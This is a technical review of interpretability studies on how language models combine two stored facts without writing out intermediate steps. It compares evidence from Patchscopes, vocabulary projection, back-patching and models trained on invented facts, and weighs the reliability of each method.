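Later work supports the idea that the bridge entity appears in several places. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They examined MQuAKE questions for which the models correctly answered both the full question and each single fact behind it. They could read bridge entities at the last token of the subject and also at the last token of the question, which the entity recall score in the LLaMA-2 study doesn't cover. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity first became readable,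 on average, at about layer 5 at the subject and layer 12 at the end of the question. If the model uses the bridge entity at the end of the question, the tests on LLaMA-2 could miss it.

Vocabulary projection has weaknesses, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge but expect to have little effect on their analysis. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the method systematically favours some tokens over others until the end of the network. In two of the models tested, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token repeated. Yang and colleagues' expectation is reasonable for the substitution test, because they compare the score for the same token at the same layer in two prompts, so a constant bias for or against "Stevie" cancels out.

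Differences in how the model represents things from layer to layer do not cancel out. Vocabulary projection assumes that every layer represents Stevie Wonder the same way the final layer does. If an early layer represents him differently, the score there will mostly pick up noise, and the pass rate will be close to one half however well the model has recalled him. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top predictions in early layers come mainly from outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because most of the vocabulary lies there, and nearly random readings would give much the same result.

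Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for some of this by learning a separate translation for each layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two methods on a 12-layer model, measuring how often each method's top token is the correct next token in ordinary text. In the second layer, the plain projection is right 3.9% of the time and the tuned lens 9.7%. In the second-to-last layer, the figures are 34.4% and 37.3%, and in the last layer both are 39.0%. The plain projection is less accurate than the tuned lens in every layer except the last, and the first-hop peaks with entity substitution are also in the last layer. Some of the rise in first-hop evidence through LLaMA-2's layers may come from the projection becoming more accurate, and the model may have recalled the bridge entity earlier than the scores suggest.

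The same mismatch affects the second hop. The researchers push the hidden state in the direction that raises "Stevie" according to the projection. If the model represents Stevie Wonder with a different direction at that layer, the test can fail even though the model would have used the singer to find his mother. The test might therefore miss real second hops, especially in the earlier layers, where the model has the most layers left to look up the second fact.

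All these errors make two-hop reasoning look rarer than it is, which supports the authors' reply. But word association, sharper outputs and luck all add false passes, and nobody knows which group of errors is larger. A pass rate can be a lower bound on prevalence only if prompts that don't trigger two-hop reasoning rarely pass. About half of such prompts would pass each test by chance, so the joint figure of about 40% could overestimate or underestimate how often LLaMA-2 reasons in two hops.

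## Where two-hop answers fail inside the network

The tests on LLaMA-2 found weaker evidence for the second hop than for the first, but they did not compare two-hop answers that succeeded with ones that failed. *Hopping Too Late*, by Biran and colleagues, makes that comparison and suggests that a model often identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers can no longer look up the second fact. This would explain how a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. It would also explain why writing out the intermediate step helps so much, since the model can then run all its layers again with "John Lennon" in the text.

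Two later studies conflict with parts of this account. In one, models often output the bridge entity instead of the correct answer. The other casts doubt on whether models resolve the hops in order.

### Comparing successes with failures

Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata by starting with bridge entities that have many recorded facts and adding a relation on each side. They then used word deletion to filter out queries that allowed shortcuts, which left 70,334 to 74,056 queries per model. The six models were LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and the open research models Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

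A failure is a query for which the model completes both one-hop prompts correctly but gets the two-hop prompt wrong. A query counts as a success if the model gets the two-hop prompt and the first hop right, whether or not it gets the second hop right. Some successes may therefore be cases where the model can't name Lennon's wife when asked directly, which would suggest a shortcut that the filter missed.

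Sampling by type of bridge entity left 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model. The two groups may contain different mixes of bridge entities, because some types had too few examples to fill their quota. Accuracy in SOCRATES varied greatly by type, so a difference between successes and failures could partly reflect a difference between types, such as countries and people.

### How Patchscopes reads a hidden state

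To find the bridge entity, the researchers used Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced as a way to have a model put its own hidden states into words. For the Lennon query it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after one layer, such as layer 8.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with the placeholder "x".
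3. At some layer of the second run, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. If it writes that x is John Lennon, an English singer, count the saved state as containing the bridge entity.

Vocabulary projection is roughly the special case of this method in which the saved state goes into the last layer. Inserting the state lower down gives the model more layers to process it, so the method can work where the projection fails. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successively higher layers, and the model's description changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

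The extra layers can also add information that was not in the saved state, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Their method guarantees only that nothing else from the original prompt enters the second run. Even if the state at "Imagine" represented only the song, the second run might retrieve the fact that Lennon performed it.

The procedure also gives many chances for a coincidental match. Biran and colleagues saved the state at every layer, inserted it at every layer of the second run, and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 continuations for one token of one query, and a single match is enough to count the bridge entity as found. *Layer-Order Inversion*, by Liu and colleagues, uses the same setup and warns that readings from early layers are often noisy and can contain common countries or cities by coincidence. Biran and colleagues did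 not report how often the method finds an unrelated entity of the same type, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### From "Imagine" to the end of the prompt

The table shows how often the researchers found the bridge entity at the last token of the first-hop phrase ("Imagine" in the example), and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Layers | Found, correct answers | Found, wrong answers | Mean layer, correct answers | Mean layer, wrong answers |
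|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The rates range from 41% to 78%, and in three of the models they are about the same for right and wrong answers. If the readings are reliable, many failures occur even though the first hop worked.

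At the end of the prompt, the researchers could read the final answer in 71% to 86% of the successes. The average layer where it first appeared was between 13 and 17 in the five smaller models and 30.7 in LLaMA 3 70B. In every model, this average is later than the one for the bridge entity at "Imagine", though by less than four of 80 layers in the 70B model. Biran and colleagues therefore propose that early layers identify Lennon at "Imagine", attention carries this information to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and later layers there retrieve Yoko Ono.

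Three tests were used to examine the middle step. One was to stop the last position from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and check whether the answer changed. The other two were for detecting Lennon at the last position, one with Patchscopes and one with vocabulary projection. At least one of the three tests was positive for 78% to 97% of the successes.

The computation at the end of the prompt evidently uses information from "Imagine", but the blocking test can't show that this information is about Lennon. The hidden state there also carries information about the song, so blocking it would also cut off a direct shortcut from the song to Ono. Inhibiting the Dallas features in Claude raised the same problem. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a more selective test, which looks for attention heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge entity but not when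 the prompt supplies it. This excludes heads that help the model answer questions in general, although a head that carried information about the song for a shortcut might still pass.

The correct answer was also readable at the end of the prompt in 33% to 65% of the cases that the model got wrong. The model may have retrieved the correct answer but ranked another word higher, or it may have completed the second hop only during the second run of Patchscopes. The latter is possible because the researchers inserted some states from late layers into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to work with than it had on the original prompt.

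### Whether the bridge entity arrives late

Biran and colleagues say that the bridge entity generally appears at higher layers in failures than in successes, which suggests that early resolution matters. The averages show this delay in some models, at 3.0 layers in LLaMA 3 8B, 2.1 in LLaMA 3 70B and 1.3 in Pythia 12B. In LLaMA 2 7B it is only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures, by 0.3 and 0.5 layers. The delay is about 9% of the network's depth in LLaMA 3 8B but less than 3% in the 70B model. The researchers give no margins of error for these averages, and the smaller differences could easily be noise.

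The averages may also understate the delay because they exclude cases in which the researchers never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity was readable in 56% of successes and 41% of failures, a difference that seems more important than a shift of 0.2 layers. For that model, a bridge entity that is often missing fits the data at least as well as one that appears late.

In failures, information also seems to leave "Imagine" earlier than in successes, at layer 7.5 on average in LLaMA 3 8B compared with 10.2. The bridge entity appears in that model's failures at layer 11.9 on average, so the end of the prompt may be copying from "Imagine" before Lennon is represented there. Every model except LLaMA 2 13B shows the earlier transfer.

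But the researchers used a looser test for the failures. Blocking attention counted as having an effect in successes only if the model stopped giving the correct answer, while in failures any change in the generated text counted, since there was no correct answer to lose. The looser test could produce earlier detections in failures even if the information moved at the same time in both groups.

### Sending a late state back to an earlier layer

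If the bridge entity forms too late for the second lookup, it should help to give it to earlier layers. Back-patching does this within a single prompt. The researchers run the prompt, save the hidden state h at one token position after a source layer s, and run the same prompt again. At a lower target layer t, they replace the state at the same position with the saved one and let the model continue:

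h(t) ← h(s), where t < s

If the hidden state at layer 20 is copied back into layer 8, it passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. This gives the model extra processing without new information or training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used patching to correct answers to two-step factual questions, raising accuracy from 20% to 50% on a small task.

For each failure, Biran and colleagues tried back-patching at the end of the first-hop phrase and, separately, at the end of the prompt. They counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair of source and target layers produced the correct answer.

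| Model | Failures | Possible layer pairs | Repaired at end of first-hop phrase | Repaired at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The "up to 66%" in Biran and colleagues' abstract comes from one position in one model, Pythia 6.9B, which also had the fewest failures to repair. The lowest figure is 32%.

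In all four LLaMA models, back-patching worked more often at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that the computation there may fail more often, but the evidence is slight. The difference is about 31 cases in LLaMA 3 8B, but only five in LLaMA 2 7B and three in LLaMA 3 70B. Both Pythia models show the opposite pattern.

### What a repair shows

A 32-layer model has 496 possible layer pairs, and a repair needs only one of them to work. Suppose that each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of producing the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the second hop. If the pairs were independent, the share of failures repaired by luck would be

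1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

This overstates the problem, because neighbouring pairs have similar effects and so do not provide 496 independent chances. But even rare accidental successes could add up to a large repair rate, and the 70B model has more than six times as many pairs.

Biran and colleagues report that back-patching preserved the correct answer in 100% of the queries the model had already answered correctly. This figure does not rule out side effects, because the table of results applies the same rule to these queries as to the ones the model got wrong. A query counts as a success if at least one pair of layers gives the correct answer, even if the other 495 pairs give a wrong one.

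They did not report a control with random or unrelated hidden states. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated states because an intervention can push the network into conditions that ordinary text doesn't produce. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports such a control for a different kind of patching, on maths word problems in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Of about 65,000 patches that had produced the correct answer, 20.7% still did so when a random vector of the same length replaced the real state. Those patches covered only 100 problems, so random vectors succeeded about 135 times per problem on average. The rate for two-hop questions could be much lower, but a rule that requires only one success still needs a baseline.

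A control for extra computation would also help. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes one for models that process images and text. The paper compares the gain from back-patching image tokens with the gain from back-patching equivalent text, attributing any gain on text to the extra layers alone. The image gain was larger for most layer choices in most settings. For two-hop queries, researchers could back-patch one-hop questions that the model gets wrong. If this corrected them nearly as often as it corrects two-hop queries, the effect would have little to do with the bridge entity being resolved late.

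The one-hop prompts showed that the model had both facts, and back-patching shows that it can often reach the right answer from a state it has already computed. Biran and colleagues go further and conclude that later layers sometimes cannot look up the second fact. That is one possible explanation, but the repaired runs might also succeed because the computation passes through more layers in total, or because the change weakens the wrong answer that had ranked first.

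Shi ran a test that was less likely to succeed by luck, using three unmodified models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt for the second hop described the bridge entity without naming it. At the end of the description, Shi inserted the hidden state that the same model produces when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence. Without the insertion, the models answered 3–6% of the questions correctly. Inserting the state in early to middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised this to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% they achieved when the prompt gave the name. Inserting it in late layers failed.

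The dependence on layer is good evidence that a bridge entity can arrive too late to be useful. It is better evidence than the repair rate because the gain comes from the same range of layers across many questions, not from the best pair for each question. Shi also tried unrelated entities, in models fine-tuned on a new fact. At a fixed layer, the correct entity raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to 54–55%, while accuracy with unrelated entities was at most 20% in any of the three models. But Shi supplied the entity from outside, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model that has to find the entity itself fails because it finds it too late.

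### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives a different account of what happens after a late first hop. It rewords queries from the *Hopping Too Late* dataset as possessives, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the bridge entity is his mother, Maria, and the answer is his father, Leopold.

The wording affects which information is available at each position. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the song, so the state at "Imagine" can depend on both. In the possessive version, the state at "mother" can depend on "Mozart" but not on "spouse", which comes later. That state is therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about his mother's spouse or ends by asking who his mother was. It promotes "Maria" in the upper layers.

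Yu and colleagues tested 568 queries on LLaMA 2 7B in which all three entities were people. For each query, they compared the model's rankings of the correct answer, the bridge entity, and the answer to a question that skipped the first relation (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze). The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of queries, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the remaining candidate in 5.3%. Because the comparison included only three names, 52.3% is not the model's accuracy on open-ended questions. The selection of queries also makes these percentages a poor estimate of how often the error occurs in general.

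To locate the cause, they measured how much each neuron raises the log probability of the model's answer w when they add its output v to the hidden state h entering that layer:

importance = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

The logit flow method adds up the scores by layer and token position. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge entity, the position of the first relation ("mother") contributed much more than when the model answered correctly.

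This seems odd, since a model that makes more use of the first hop should do better at the second. Yu and colleagues explain it by how late the first-hop answer reaches the end of the prompt. On one-hop prompts, layers 7 to 20 fill in what the model knows about a person, and layers 20 to 31 combine this with the relation to find the answer. In the failed two-hop queries, "Maria" reaches the end of the prompt at about layer 28, after the layers that would have filled in facts about her, and only the last few layers remain to find her spouse. Those layers raise the probability of "Leopold", but the copied signal raises the probability of "Maria" more.

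Yu and colleagues point out that this partly agrees with Biran and colleagues, because the bridge entity still appears late. But here the late layers do hold some of the knowledge needed for the second hop, and the model answers wrongly because the bridge entity outscores the correct answer. This could explain why the correct answer was so often readable in queries that the models got wrong. It would also explain some of the back-patching repairs, since a patch that happened to weaken "Maria" could make "Leopold" the top answer without improving retrieval.

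The restriction to people probably makes the bridge entity and the correct answer closer in likelihood. "Maria" fits after "spouse is", whereas "Texas" is a strange answer to a question about a capital. But models can still name the bridge entity when it is the wrong kind of word. Shi found that 25–56% of the two-hop errors of fine-tuned models named the bridge entity, as when a model gave "England" as a head of state. Those models had just been trained to produce that word, which may have made the error more likely than in ordinary use.

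Yu and colleagues then built back attention, which lets lower layers attend to higher-layer states from other positions. With it, a one-layer transformer trained on arithmetic matched a two-layer one, and four existing language models improved on five reasoning datasets. We would expect these gains if the problem were that information becomes available too late. But like back-patching, the method gives the model more computation as well as earlier access to the bridge entity, so we can't tell from the gains alone which of the two helped.

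### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Both accounts assume that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this order with their Patchscopes readings of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on correctly answered MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. The table shows the average layers at which the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's last token and the final answer became readable at the end of the question.

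| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, final answer | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears in an earlier layer than even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that the model therefore can't be working through the hops in order, one layer after another.

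The averages give this only modest support. The reversal appears in one of the six comparisons, and GPT-J shows no such reversal at four hops, though it had only 42 four-hop questions. When the researchers reduce noise by keeping only the tenth of the Patchscopes outputs most similar to the question, the reversal in Llama 3 shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8.

Counts of individual questions are stronger evidence. Among Llama 3 questions for which both entities were readable, the answer appeared strictly before the other entity in 37.2% of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0% of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two-hop queries, which is true of the averages but not of more than a third of these individual questions. The averages in *Hopping Too Late* could hide a similar share of inversions.

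Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, with different probabilities, and that attention in later layers selects the answer, rather than the model following a strict sequence. The wording of a question may favour an answer at the last token before the model has identified every bridge entity. They call this an "intuition-like" signal and suggest that shortcuts occur when this signal directly determines the answer.

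They tested how much the signal matters by adding noise to the subject, saving the resulting hidden states, and inserting them one at a time into a clean run. The more an insertion lowered the probability of the correct answer, the more the state it replaced had contributed. In GPT-J, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more. The Llama 3 result is closer to what the sequential account predicts, so the early signal may be readable in that model but have little effect on its answer.

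Liu and colleagues also think back-patching works for a different reason: inserting a late state into an early layer makes the model more likely to recall facts from later in the chain. Their account and the sequential one both predict that back-patching will repair some failures, so the repair rates are not evidence for one over the other.

### What decoding order can prove

The architecture allows a hidden state at "Imagine" after layer 12 to affect the end of the prompt only from layer 13 onwards. If the model had fully computed the answer, Yoko Ono, at the end of the prompt by layer 10, a representation of Lennon that first formed at "Imagine" in layer 12 could not have helped. A genuine inversion would therefore rule out the proposed sequence for that query.

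An inversion measured with Patchscopes may not be genuine, however. The method reports the first layer at which a reading succeeds, and the network may represent Lennon several layers earlier in a form that Patchscopes can't decode. A state from the end of the prompt might also contain only separate pieces of information that the second run combines into the answer. And only the first success counts, so a single chance match in an early layer is enough to make a common answer, such as a country, appear too soon.

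The expected order is also weak evidence that the second hop used the result of the first. A model could recall Lennon at "Imagine" as one of many facts about the song, then reach Ono a few layers later through her direct association with the song. Patchscopes would still show Lennon first and Ono second, as it would if the model had composed the two facts.

The hops may also overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) follows chains of facts in a small model that runs the same four layers repeatedly. In the chains it examines, a score for the next entity rose from 0.003 to 0.40 while the score for the current entity rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell only to 0.42. In such a case, there may be no clear answer to which entity came first. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports, however, that other models trained on controlled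 facts handle earlier hops in shallower layers.

Interventions at particular layers are more informative than reading order. Besides inserting bridge entities, Shi blocked attention to the end of the first-hop phrase from a chosen layer onwards, on questions that the unmodified models answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the correct answers and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%. The model therefore keeps using that position until quite late, even though a bridge entity must be inserted there much earlier to help. The second hop seems to span many layers, so a simple split between early layers for the first hop and late layers for the second is unlikely.

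Blocking attention from the early layers removed only 40–48% of the correct answers across the three models. The rest survived without further access to the position where the bridge entity should form. The models may have reached those answers by shortcuts or by forming the bridge entity at a later position, where Liu and colleagues could also read it. Either way, those answers did not depend on the main route that *Hopping Too Late* describes, in which the bridge entity forms at the end of the first-hop phrase and then moves to the end of the prompt.

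## What models trained on controlled facts show about the cause

Researchers usually can't tell which facts appeared together in a pretrained model's training data, so some train models on invented facts instead. They choose every fact and every combination of facts that the model sees, then test it on combinations it cannot have memorised. Their results suggest that the second hop is weak because a model may be able to use a fact there only if it used the fact that way during training.

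### Long training on invented facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues built a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an 8-layer transformer on it from scratch. Each fact consists of three tokens for an entity, a relation and another entity. A two-hop query gives the first entity and two relations, and the model has to predict the last entity.

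The researchers trained the model on all 40,000 single facts. They also chained 95% of the facts into two-hop examples and trained the model on some of these examples, about 7.2 for each fact in that 95%. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted nearly all its training data but had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the new combinations of facts from the 95%. When the researchers trained it for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on these combinations approached 100%. Researchers call such late improvement "grokking". The model's accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

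Wang and colleagues explain both results by what the model has to store. If it memorises every answer, it stores all the single facts and all the two-hop examples:

40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600

If it composes, it stores the single facts in its lower layers for the first hop, plus a second copy in its upper layers of those that serve as second hops:

40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000 at most

Training penalises large weights, which favours the solution that stores less, although the model takes a long time to learn it. The more two-hop examples there are per fact, the more the model must store to memorise them. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

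The model needs the second copy because its upper layers can't retrieve facts stored in lower layers. Set-aside facts never serve as second hops in training, so nothing pushes the model to store them in the upper layers too. When the model failed on these facts, layer 5 still represented the bridge entity and the second relation, and the only thing missing was the second fact in the upper layers.

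The same kind of model did not have this problem when comparing two entities, for example by age. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, and this worked for set-aside facts too. Greenblatt found a similar difference in commercial models, which are much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the sum to look up something else.

### Teaching invented facts to pretrained models

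Balesni and colleagues took pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 693 invented chains. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

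The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they didn't, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled between questions.

Storing the two facts in the wrong order, with the second in earlier layers than the first, doesn't seem to explain the models' failure. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training first-hop facts into the lower layers and second-hop facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

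The results were different when the second fact was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. Across 17 small datasets, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If it could recall the real fact behind each of those correct answers when asked directly, it combined the pairs it knew about 31% of the time (0.20 / 0.65). This is strong evidence of composition, because the model can't have read about an invented person and Scala's creator together. Success again varied considerably with the type of bridge entity and answer.

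Balesni and colleagues conclude that one fact from pretraining is enough for latent two-hop reasoning. They only tested cases where the first hop was an invented fact and the second a real one, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence. They found the result surprising and left the explanation to later work.

### Four test sets for one pair of facts

Wang and colleagues' set-aside test chained two set-aside facts, so it could not show which hop caused the failure. To find out, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used four kinds of test query in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same four kinds and traces the failure furthest into the network. Its model is again an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop examples.

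Suppose a model is trained on two invented facts, that Mirel's teacher is Dovan and that Dovan's home town is Kesh, but never on the query about the home town of Mirel's teacher. The variable is whether each fact also appears in other two-hop training examples. If Dovan is also Sorn's brother, training might include a question about the home town of Sorn's brother, which uses Dovan's home town as the second hop. It might also include a question about the rival of Mirel's teacher, which uses the identity of Mirel's teacher as the first hop.

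In the test set names, I (in-distribution) marks a fact from the pool used in two-hop training examples, and O (out-of-distribution) marks a fact that appeared in training only by itself. The first letter describes the first hop.

| Test set | Mirel's teacher is Dovan | Dovan's home town is Kesh | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | in the two-hop pool | in the two-hop pool | about 100% |
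| OI | only by itself | in the two-hop pool | over 80% |
| IO | in the two-hop pool | only by itself | near zero |
| OO | only by itself | only by itself | near zero |

The model can therefore use a new first hop, though it learns to do so later and less completely. But it can't use a new second hop. It fails on IO and OO even though it answers "Kesh" when asked directly for Dovan's home town.

To test the role of the second hop more precisely, Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop in all training examples but left them in the first. The model then failed whenever one of these facts was the second hop, but its accuracy on other queries did not change. It also learned to answer queries sooner if their second fact had appeared more often as a second hop in training.

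*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports a stricter limit. Models could use a fact learned from one-hop questions as the first or second hop only if it had appeared in that same position in a two-hop question during training. The two lines of work agree about the second hop but not the first. Success on OI came late in training, so training length might explain the difference.

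The fine-tuning results fit this division quite well. The models failed on chains of two invented facts, which resemble OO. The chains from an invented person to a real programming language resemble OI if pretraining used the real facts as second hops. If so, models should also fail on the reverse arrangement, in which a real fact comes first and an invented one second.

### What the upper layers learn

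Zhang and colleagues swapped hidden states at layer 5, where the model represents the bridge entity, to find out how it handles a new first hop. They took a two-hop query from training that passes through Dovan and replaced the state for Dovan with the one the model forms when it completes a different single fact whose answer is Dovan, such as the name of Sorn's brother. If the model still gives the right answer, the two states are interchangeable.

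Early in training this rarely worked. It began to work for states from facts in the two-hop pool at about the time accuracy on II rose, and later for states from set-aside facts, as accuracy on OI rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered the success rate, so the output did depend on that position. A new first hop probably works once it produces the same internal representation of "Dovan" that the upper layers can already use.

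The second hop needs a different explanation. When the model completes the single fact about Dovan's home town, its lower layers have already found Kesh by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn that state into an output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map W from the state at the relation's position in layer 5 to the final state at the same position:

h(final) ≈ W h(5)

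The fit was almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop queries. Blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 gave a matching result. The model still completed most single facts when the relation's position could not attend to the entity, but its accuracy on two-hop queries fell to nearly zero when the second relation's position could not attend to the bridge entity.

These tests show where each lookup happens, but not that the upper layers lack the set-aside facts. A poor linear fit is expected for any two-hop query, because the model still has to bring the bridge entity to the second relation's position from elsewhere.

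A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took the trained model and taught layers 6 to 8 the 2,000 set-aside facts, presenting each fact as a pair of layer-5 hidden states instead of as tokens. They added no two-hop examples that used these facts. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially, as expected if the upper layers had lacked only a usable copy of the facts.

### Running the same layers twice

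A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of a fact, because a fact stored once is available on every pass. Zhang and colleagues trained one in which the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four. This works only if the first pass produces the bridge entity in a form that the same layers can use as input. In the looped model, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the same entity's state at layer 1 when it was an ordinary input token, compared with about zero in the standard model.

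They tried two designs of looped model, on invented facts and on real ones from Wikidata.

| Looped model and facts | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The top row may somewhat overstate accuracy. An appendix to the same paper reports about 80% on OI and 60% on OO for the shared-layer model. Deeper looped models did better on the harder sets, so the table may show results for a deeper one. Even the appendix figures are a large gain over near-zero accuracy.

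Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers lets a model combine set-aside facts, though it learns this much more slowly than ordinary combinations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports success with models that can repeat their layers more times, and the extra repeats also let them follow longer chains, up to a point. But a looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) still made errors outside its training distribution, even though it had the bridge entity before the second pass and its layers could recall each individual fact. So the problem is probably not only where the model stores facts.

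Changing the training data can also help, without looping. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an ordinary 8-layer transformer on each fact in two formats. In the second format, a placeholder token moved the fact to the position of a second hop. With a small set of 200 entities, the model eventually combined set-aside facts perfectly, though none of them had appeared in a two-hop training example.

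This result weakens the strict version of the exposure hypothesis, in which a fact must appear in a two-hop example to become usable as a second hop. But position alone was not enough. The model failed on the set-aside facts when Venuto and Venuto used the new format only for those facts. It also needed to see the other facts in that format, along with two-hop examples that used those other facts. They think the shared format connects the set-aside facts to a skill the model learned on the others.

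### The hypothesis for pretrained models

Ordinary text contains few explicit two-hop questions, but it can still give a model practice at second hops. In the sentence "He went back to the country where Fado began and found work in its capital, Lisbon," predicting "Lisbon" without a shortcut requires identifying Portugal and then recalling its capital. Sentences like this are probably common for countries. Text that describes a year indirectly and then depends on what else happened that year must be much rarer. If models need practice at second hops, their success should vary by type of fact. Consistent with this, models do better on country questions than on year questions in SOCRATES.

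Wang and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why LLaMA-2 showed stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second. The hypothesis also fits the cases where Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity but the model still answered wrongly. Back-patching would help there because it returns the bridge entity to layers that do store the second fact.

A lack of practice with the second hop explains the SOCRATES readings less well. In the small models, the bridge entity was readable whether or not the model could use it. Ye and colleagues could decode it from 92% of states for facts in the two-hop pool before the model had learned to combine any facts. If lack of practice were the only problem for year questions, Patchscopes should have detected years as often as countries in pretrained models, but it detected them less often.

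Researchers could test this directly on a model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could estimate how often each fact serves as a second hop in the training text and check whether that frequency predicts success, after accounting for how famous the entities are and whether shortcuts exist. None of the experiments above does this, so the explanation for country and year questions remains a guess.

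There are also good reasons to doubt that pretrained models store facts the way these small models do. The invented worlds have no regularities, and each fact has one fixed wording. A well-known fact appears in thousands of different sentences in pretraining data, and pretrained models have many more layers, so they may store the fact in several places even without specific training on second hops. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and with two-token names, but those models still learned only invented facts.

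These experiments also train models on unrealistically many two-hop examples. Zhang and colleagues cite about 5.4 two-hop examples per single fact as the level above which models begin to generalise, but the ratio they cite for the facts in a common benchmark of real questions is about 0.5. Even their Wikidata test uses an unusually dense network of facts, built around 100 well-connected people.

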